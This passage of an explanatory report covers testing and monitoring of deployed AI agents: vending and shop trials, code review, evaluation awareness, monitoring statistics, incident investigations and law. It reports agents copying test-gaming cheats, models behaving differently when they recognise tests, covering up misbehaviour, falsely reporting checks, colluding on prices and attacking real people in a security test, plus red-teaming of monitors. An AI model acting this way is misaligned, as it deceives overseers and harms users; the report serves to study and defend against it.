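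Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly give each user one of two versions. Four of the other five assembled their cases from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth had experts write them from scratch. Some teams said collecting and labelling cases took months, and one team, which adapts its agent to each client, said a standard benchmark wasn't feasible.

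Only 31 survey respondents said who or what checks the agent's output. Of these, 74% (23 people) said that people do, 52% that a language model does, and 42% that fixed rules do. Teams that used a language model as a judge typically sent the answers it judged with low confidence to an expert, along with a random sample of the rest.

Several teams limited what the agent could do when they released it. One agent that investigates software outages could read the live systems but not change them, and wrote reports for engineers. Others worked in a copy of the system, and their changes had to pass automatic checks before they reached the real one. Teams often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

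When people review an agent's work, a good record reflects the combined performance of the agent and its reviewers. If a shop's employees check every refund and correct one in ten, customers may see almost no mistakes, even though the agent has a 10% error rate. If the shop then removed the employees, it would be using the agent in a way it had never tested, without review.

Pan and colleagues found most participants through professional networks and events, and the teams they interviewed were mainly in the Americas. They also studied only agents that had reached users, not abandoned projects, so nobody can use their data to tell which kinds of test separate successful agents from unsuccessful ones.

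### A simulated vending machine and a real one

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, developed Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and tries to make money. In the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with a human baseline of $844, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real shop that went less well. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a newer model, ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The store was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

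The agent did some of the tasks tested in the simulation competently. It found suppliers for unusual requests and reordered products that were running low. But it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. Customers talked it into discounts and free items. When one customer questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff because nearly all its customers were staff, it said it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days.

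In the simulation, the agent's tools let it send emails, research products and check its stock and cash. In the real shop, customers could also message the agent, and many of its losses came from those chats. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. A good result in the simulation was therefore weak evidence of how the agent would respond to someone who kept asking for a discount.

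The two results aren't fully comparable, because they come from different models and because the shop's customers, unlike most, test AI for a living. The trial also produced behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. For about a day, the agent claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic still doesn't know what triggered this.

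Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers, a better web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and it opened in New York and London. Anthropic considers the required research one of the most effective changes, but it also changed the model and the tools, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

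A second agent, which acted as the shopkeeper's manager, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model, which Anthropic suggests gave them many of the same blind spots.

Employees could still manipulate the improved shop. The agents nearly agreed to a contract that set the price in advance for onions to be delivered in January. American law has banned this kind of contract since 1958. After someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. In a vote on the manager agent's name, the shopkeeper accepted without evidence one employee's claim that a whole department had backed a colleague's suggestion.

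Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases. They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The second phase's rising profits alone would not have led a manager to expect this, though reading about the onions and the vote might have.

Lessons from real deployments also shaped the simulation Vending-Bench 2, which includes suppliers who act against the agent's interests, according to the research group Epoch AI. It simulates a full year and averages the results of five runs for each model. In August 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing machines and email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they soon began to coordinate prices.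 GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, which could not have happened in a simulation with only one agent. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

### A store and a café

According to Claw Times, Andon Labs thought by 2026 that running vending machines had become too easy for the leading models, so it gave agents larger businesses. An agent called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco, where it chooses the products, sets the prices and manages two employees. Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs formally employs both and guarantees their pay, so they can't lose wages because of the agent's mistakes.

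Luna's early problems were with orders, such as the excess candles reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the summer Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself. In September, an SFGate reporter found no customers in the store, which was losing money quickly.

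A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona has had similar problems. Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, started in April with a budget of $21,000. It arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a month it had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove, according to Andon Labs (quoted in Willison, 2026). In November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

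The café's losses are poor evidence about the agents. Some of the early spending went on setup, many new cafés with human managers also lose money, and Andon Labs has no identical café run by a person to compare it with. The ordering mistakes are better evidence. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that Mona lost access to its earlier orders once they no longer fit into the text the model can process at once. If so, a test of a few days could easily miss the fault, because all the orders would still fit.

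### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a more controlled comparison. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified grades an agent's code by running automated tests, but in a real project, maintainers also decide whether to accept the code. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 contributions by agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the automated tests.

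Maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges, so METR measured how strict they were by including human-written changes already known to be good, LeadDev explains. If maintainers accepted only 80% of those, for example, an agent with a 40% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the agents did about half as well as the benchmark suggested. On average, the share of the agents' work that maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to daily.dev.

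Some of the rejected code was just badly written. Other contributions broke unrelated parts of the program or failed at their main task, so the automated tests had missed functional failures as well as poor style.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally receives comments and revises. Newer agents may do better, although METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the benchmark scores.

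Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that people in these projects often wrote tests to check one particular change. Such a test may reject a correct solution that works differently. A benchmark score can therefore be too high for some tasks and too low for others, and these errors may not cancel out.

Benchmarks contain many programming tasks partly because a computer can grade them quickly. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied had no equally quick check. For example, a mistake by an agent that handles insurance approvals may show up only later, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

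A test made up only of tasks that are easy to grade overstates an agent's success rate whenever the agent is better at those tasks than at the rest of its work. Suppose an agent handles customer claims for a shop, and 70% of the claims have a clear answer in the order database. The agent gets 95% of these right. The other 30% require judgement, such as whether a scratch counts as damage, and it gets 70% of those right. Its success rate would be 95% on a benchmark of clear cases, but 87.5% with real customers.

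### Simulated and physical robots

Robots allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can run the same control software in a simulator and on a real machine. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, recreated in a simulator scenes in which a Google robot had handled everyday objects. They adjusted the simulated camera images and arm movements to match the real ones. On three kinds of task, including picking up a drinks can and opening a drawer, the correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

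That is a strong result, but it partly reflects how much the versions of the software differed. On the drinks-can task, real success rates ranged from 13% to 92%, and almost any sensible simulation would distinguish the best version from the worst. The simulation was less reliable at ranking the best versions. One succeeded in 92% of real attempts but only 71% of simulated ones, while another succeeded in about 85% of both, so the simulation ranked them in the wrong order.

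### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it notices that it is in a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a model the institute examined before release nearly always considered that it might be in a test.

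A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem only if it behaves differently in them. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 5% of those it classifies as real. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, it will break the rule in 1.4% of tests and 4.6% of real conversations. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1.4% more precisely.

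Anthropic has tried to detect when its models recognise that they are being tested, including when they don't mention it. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines each test transcript, and a judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed awareness that influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

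A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Claude model, during a security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In recreations of the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

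The refund agent might recognise a test from small details, such as order numbers that all begin with the same digits or customers who never make spelling mistakes. Shadow running removes many of these clues because the claims are real, but the agent could still notice that its payments never go through.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use several that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether a rule-breaking shortcut passes from one agent to another. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

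Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the expected wrong answer for that test's input. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected.

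These results come from separate experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
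| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations, and both could be right. The label may act as permission, since agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled accepted than when it was labelled rejected. The record also shows agents a working method they might not have thought of, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat.

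Agents continued to cheat when they moved to a new problem with an empty record. When the conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Starting a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes removed most of this difference, leaving 39% against 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours without any labels. He planted one agent that always cheated. How far cheating spread depended heavily on the problem. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although those networks also contained a planted cheater.

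Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no labels, compared with 82% when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. A check that wrongly approves one refund may do the shop more damage than the refund itself if other agents can see the approval.

Not every model showed the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may change with the setting. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The tasks also gave agents no honest way to pass, whereas a refund agent usually has a permitted option that works.

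Other researchers have seen cheating spread among agents without having planted it. In Paglieri and colleagues' study of 100 research agents, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader after the group had solved 37 problems honestly. The trick spread through a shared library and helped the group clear the other 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24% of the agents warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

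It's harder to tell how strong this effect is in real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. The shop would have to test several of its own agents together, with the same shared notes they will have at work, to find out whether they influence each other.

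### Which tests have predicted best

Nobody has put the same agents through every kind of test and then followed them into use, so any ranking of the tests has to combine separate comparisons. Early field results have the best record of predicting later behaviour. Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, and the gap has barely changed since the first few million miles. The tricks that worked on Anthropic's AI shopkeeper in the office also foreshadowed what happened in the newsroom.

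Early results predict later behaviour well only while conditions stay similar. Waymo's record on city streets was little help in predicting that its cars would drive into closed freeway lanes. A refund agent that has done well for a month with customers in one country may still have trouble with those in another, which is one reason to keep monitoring it after release.

Review by the people who will use the work is probably the next best predictor. The maintainers in METR's study found serious faults that the automated tests had missed, although METR didn't follow the accepted code to see whether it caused trouble later. Simulations have ranked robots well when their abilities differ widely, but they have been poor at predicting what determined customers will try. Fixed benchmarks are useful for comparing versions of an agent, but their scores are unreliable estimates of success in real work.

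None of these studies measured how well replay or shadow running predicts results after release. Shadow running clearly suits the shop because it uses the shop's actual customers and can't send any of them money by mistake. The shop could test how well it predicts errors with fairly little work, by comparing the error rate in shadow running with the rate in the first few hundred conversations the agent handles itself, while employees still approve every payment.

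## How are agents monitored after release?

Even a successful trial can't show how the refund agent will behave next month, when customers, couriers and perhaps the model itself have changed, so the shop has to keep checking the agent while it works. Its engineers need to explain runs that went wrong and notice if the success rate falls. Their hardest job is to catch the rare run that does serious harm.

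*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys current practice for NIST, the US government's standards institute. The researchers held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how. One participant said it was unclear what to do after a monitor detects something unusual. Because the report collects opinions, it shows which problems practitioners notice but not how common those problems are.

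It divides monitoring into six categories, which for the refund agent might mean the following checks.

| Category | What the shop might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the agent still decides claims correctly |
| Operations | Whether the agent and its tools respond on time |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand its messages |
| Security | Whether impostors obtain other people's addresses |
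| Compliance | Whether it follows consumer and privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it refuses some groups of customers more often |

### What a trace has to contain

Suppose the shop's accountant notices that the agent paid for one kettle twice. The chat shows only a polite conversation that ends with a refund. To reconstruct the run, an engineer needs a trace with the following records.

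| Record | Example from the kettle run | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | The versions of the model, scaffold and refund policy, and the temperature | Whether the agent has changed since |
| Text the model received | Instructions, messages, stored notes, and a list of anything the scaffold cut for length | What information the agent had when it acted |
| Tool calls and replies | A request to refund $40, then a timeout error | Whether the trouble began with the agent or a tool |
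| Approvals | An employee approved the second payment at 14:07 after reading a summary | Whether a person could have caught the mistake |
| State changes | Two payments in the payment company's ledger | What happened to the money |

In this case, the first payment went through but the confirmation never arrived, so the agent treated the timeout as a failure and requested the refund again. Judging by the tool replies alone, the shop would appear to have paid once, so the trace also needs to include the ledger. It needs the approval record too, because the employee's summary may not have mentioned the earlier attempt.

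These records are usually kept in different places. The scaffold logs the conversation, the model's provider logs the requests it receives, and the payment company keeps the ledger. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring. The shop can make the records easier to combine by giving each run a number and attaching it to every tool call. Without that number, the engineer has to match records by time and amount, which is difficult if the shop paid several $40 refunds that afternoon.

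The scaffold should write the trace, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. The agent also shouldn't have permission to edit the trace. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The trace should also include any reasoning the model writes out, though the reasons a model gives aren't necessarily what caused its action.

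A complete trace contains addresses, photographs and complaints, so keeping it creates a privacy risk. Rao and colleagues note that companies may not be able to share logs containing personal data without consent. The shop could remove customers' names before sending a trace to the model's provider. But if the agent had confused two customers with the same name, removing the names would also remove the evidence of that mistake.

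### Replaying a run and running it again

To replay a run, the engineer uses software that steps through the trace and shows each message, tool call and reply in order. The software doesn't need to run the model again, so she sees the same events every time. She can see what happened in that run, for example that the timeout came before the second payment request.

Running the agent again calls the model afresh on the same task and produces a new trajectory. This may differ from the original, so one new run is weak evidence of what happened the first time. Suppose the agent pays twice in 5% of the runs where the first request times out. In 20 new runs with that timeout, there is a 36% chance that it never pays twice, and an engineer might conclude that the fault had disappeared.

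She needs the replay to see where the run went wrong, and new runs to measure how often the agent makes that mistake and whether a change prevents it. If the trace includes a copy of the database at the moment of the timeout, she can start each new run from there and skip the earlier conversation. Suppose she adds an instruction to check the ledger before repeating a payment. The agent pays twice in 5 of 100 runs with the old instructions and in none of 100 with the new ones. The change has probably helped, but by the rule of three, the agent could still pay twice in up to 3% of such runs.

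### Detecting a fall from 95% to 90%

Suppose the refund agent has handled 95% of claims correctly for months, and its true success rate then falls to 90%. It now makes twice as many mistakes, but a manager who reads ten conversations a day would see only one mistake a day instead of one every two days. To detect the change reliably, employees have to check a random sample of claims. If the old success rate is p₀ and the new one is p₁, the number of claims they need is approximately

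n = (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real fall, called power. For a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test (one that looks only for a fall), z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. With success rates of 95% and 90%, the formula gives about 150 claims. At $4 a check, that costs the shop $600.

The formula is approximate because mistakes come in whole numbers. Among 150 claims, the shop should expect 7.5 mistakes at the old rate and 15 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 13 or more mistakes, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% and the chance of detecting the new rate is about 75%. With an alarm at 12 or more, these chances are about 7% and 83%.

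The formula also treats the old success rate as exactly known. If the shop has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 340 claims from before the change and 340 from after.

A shop that repeats the test every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, will also get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. One alternative is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence claim by claim. Each mistake adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, to a running total. Each correct decision subtracts ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054, but the total never drops below zero. It takes about 13 correct decisions to cancel one mistake. If the shop raises an alarm when the total reaches 4, it should get roughly one false alarm per 4,500 checked claims, compared with about one per 3,000 for weekly batches of 150. It should notice a fall to 90% accuracy after about 160 claims on average.

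All of these methods require labels that show which decisions were correct. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that describes such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after release. Complaints are easier to collect but biased, because customers often complain when the agent wrongly refuses them but probably won't when it gives them too much money. Similarly, one participant in the NIST workshops expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys.

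The shop can monitor some warning signs without labels, such as changes in how often the agent asks for a photograph, how many tools it calls, how much it refunds on average and how often it hands a customer to an employee. If handovers double overnight, something has changed, but it may only be that the shop has started selling fragile glassware. The agent can also become less accurate without any of these figures changing.

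When the success rate falls, the engineers can rerun their 200 stored test cases, several times each. If the agent does worse on them than before, the model, the scaffold or a tool has probably changed. Otherwise, the customers have more likely changed. Comparing success rates within each type of claim would show, for instance, whether the agent has become worse at gift-card claims or is just receiving more of them in January.

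### A thousand false alarms for nine true ones

A random sample of 150 claims can detect a fall in the success rate, but it will almost never include harmful runs that occur once in 10,000. A retailer much larger than the shop might have agents that complete 100,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful. The retailer has a language model read every trace. This monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

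The monitor flags 9 harmful runs a day, along with 1% of the other 99,990 runs, or about 1,000, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. If an employee needs five minutes to investigate each alarm, the retailer must pay for 84 hours of work every day. Someone who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may also dismiss the next one without reading it properly.

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless runs. The retailer could reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more harmful runs.

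A common response is to add further checks. Fixed rules, such as one that flags any refund larger than the price of the order, can catch some harm with almost no false alarms. For the rest, a slower and more capable model can reread the runs the monitor flagged. In the table, this model is assumed to flag 90% of the harmful runs it rereads and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Check | Runs examined | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
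|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 |
| More capable model | 1,009 | 8 | 50 |

Employees now must investigate 58 alarms a day, but the retailer misses one more harmful run. The calculation also assumes that the two models make independent mistakes. If they are versions of the same model, an excuse that misleads one may mislead the other, and the additional check will remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

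The retailer should also have employees read a random sample of runs that no check has flagged. This is an inefficient way to find harm, because the monitor misses only one harmful run a day among about 99,000 unflagged ones. Employees who read 1,000 of them daily would find one about every 99 days. But without such a sample, the retailer can't discover kinds of harm that its monitor doesn't recognise, or easily confirm from live traffic that the monitor catches 90% of harmful runs. It could mix invented harmful runs into the traffic and count how many the monitor flags, but these would include only the kinds of harm that someone had thought of.

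Employees can read more of the runs where a mistake would be expensive, such as refunds over $150, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as in importance sampling. Human review gets harder to sustain as use grows. Rao and colleagues report that participants worried about its cost, and cite a warning that people may not be able to follow live systems because they are fast and complex.

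A monitor that catches 90% of accidental harm may catch less when an agent or customer tries to evade it. METR had a staff member spend three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and later had two researchers do the same at OpenAI. Both exercises, reported in March and October 2026, uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Monitoring also has to cover everywhere agents run, including a company's own tests. For example, OpenAI learned of a serious incident in July 2026 about a week late, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

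### What a provider can see of agents at work

The shop can follow every run of its own agent, but no one else's. A model's provider sees the actions of thousands of agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such data to describe how people use and supervise agents.

The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface for developers. They also studied sessions of Claude Code, which the company can follow from start to finish. Claude classified the records because privacy limits prevented the researchers from inspecting them by hand.

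Claude Code mostly worked alone for short periods, with a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest periods, measured at the 99.9th percentile, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall may be partly due to new users, who had doubled the user base by mid-February.

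People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could act without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Working periods that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. Other explanations also fit. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. New users also start with settings that require approval, and some may change them only because the requests are tiresome.

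Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that it asks more often when it is more likely to make a mistake, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

Among the tool calls from customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. These figures are reassuring, but the true share of calls with human involvement is probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none. Involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly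 complex ones.

The sample provides little information about refund agents. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and customer service accounted for at most a few per cent. Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample than agents that finish quickly. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, but Anthropic couldn't tell which.

Anthropic's most serious limitation is that it can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one run. If the refund agent used Claude, Anthropic might see two reasonable requests to pay $40. Only the shop could easily see that both were for the same kettle, but it couldn't see that the same model was paying refunds twice at fifty other shops. Rao and colleagues also say that developers, hosts and providers have only partial information. Sharing traces would help, but it would also spread customers' data more widely.

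Anthropic concludes that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its best evidence also comes from programming, where a user who interrupts too late can usually undo a bad edit. The same isn't true of some other actions an agent might take, such as issuing a refund.

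### Finding out why an agent misbehaved

The shop can use a trace to find out that its agent reported checking the courier's page when it hadn't, but the trace doesn't reveal why the model produces such false reports. The cause may be an ambiguous instruction, which the shop can correct, or something in the model's training, which only the developer can examine.

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating the root causes of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions. METR wants AI companies to record these incidents and examine the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead the investigations, or at least review them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that an earlier METR report documented 44 such incidents, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

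Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agent had tried to deceive anyone, whether several agents had worked together, and whether they would have gone further in slightly different circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as training tasks that had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedy addressed it.

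METR thinks outside investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. A more thorough investigation would use ablation, which here means removing part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing a narrower set of findings sooner.

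The first large trial of the idea fell well short of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. According to Semafor, the three spent six days there over three visits and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, according to METR's opening statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026). They also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

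There was so much text that the investigators had to rely on OpenAI's models to read much of it, and at least one of the models' summaries made an agent's behaviour look more innocent than it was. An investigation can therefore have the same weakness as a monitor if the model that reads the evidence is closely related to the model being investigated.

Critics objected less to METR's work than to its terms. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, pointed out that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) also calls for the government to examine systemic failures, with regulation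 in mind.

Before this dispute, *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed compulsory investigations by an agency that could obtain the access it needed to find an incident's cause, then require all relevant AI providers to improve their security and safety procedures. The proposal covered only the most extreme threats to national security, so it would not apply to an agent that leaked a few addresses.

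Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Participants in the NIST workshops said that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that organisations have little incentive to report incidents. Voluntary access is quicker to arrange than a new agency, and it let METR's three investigators learn things that OpenAI had not published. But under a voluntary system, a company can refuse access or limit the questions, and it is most likely to do so when the answers would embarrass it, which is when access matters most.

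Investigations help other companies only if the findings reach them. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national database of AI incidents. Supporters argue that companies could find shared causes by comparing incidents. Existing databases are hard to combine because each uses its own criteria, according to a paper cited by Rao and colleagues. One workshop participant also complained that these databases depend heavily on news coverage. Such coverage would probably miss small failures, such as a repeated double refund of $40.

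### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its main duties on monitoring apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of their purpose:

- Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life.
- Article 72 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to collect and analyse data on how it performs in use, following a written plan.
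- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The provider normally has to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could make it harder to find the cause. This rule is important for language-model agents because a company can replace a model or rewrite its instructions within minutes.

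These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as lifts.

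California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's law, SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

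New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million.

| Law | Agents covered | Who reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants | The system's provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
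| California SB 53 | Those that run on a frontier model, for critical incidents only | The model's developer | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Those that run on a large developer's frontier model, for critical incidents only | The model's developer | January 2027 |

The refund agent isn't high-risk under the EU Act, because handling refund claims isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If it ran on a frontier model, that model's developer might have duties in California or New York, but a double payment or a leaked address would be far too minor to count as a critical safety incident. If the same shop built an agent to screen job applicants in Europe, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would eventually need a monitoring plan. Driverless cars are mostly outside all three laws. The EU regulates them through its vehicle rules, and American operators report crashes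 to NHTSA.

The shop's strictest deadline may come from an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If the shop has European customers and its agent gives one customer's address to another, the law can require the shop to notify the authorities within 72 hours of discovering the leak.

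## How is harm limited when an agent does something unforeseen?

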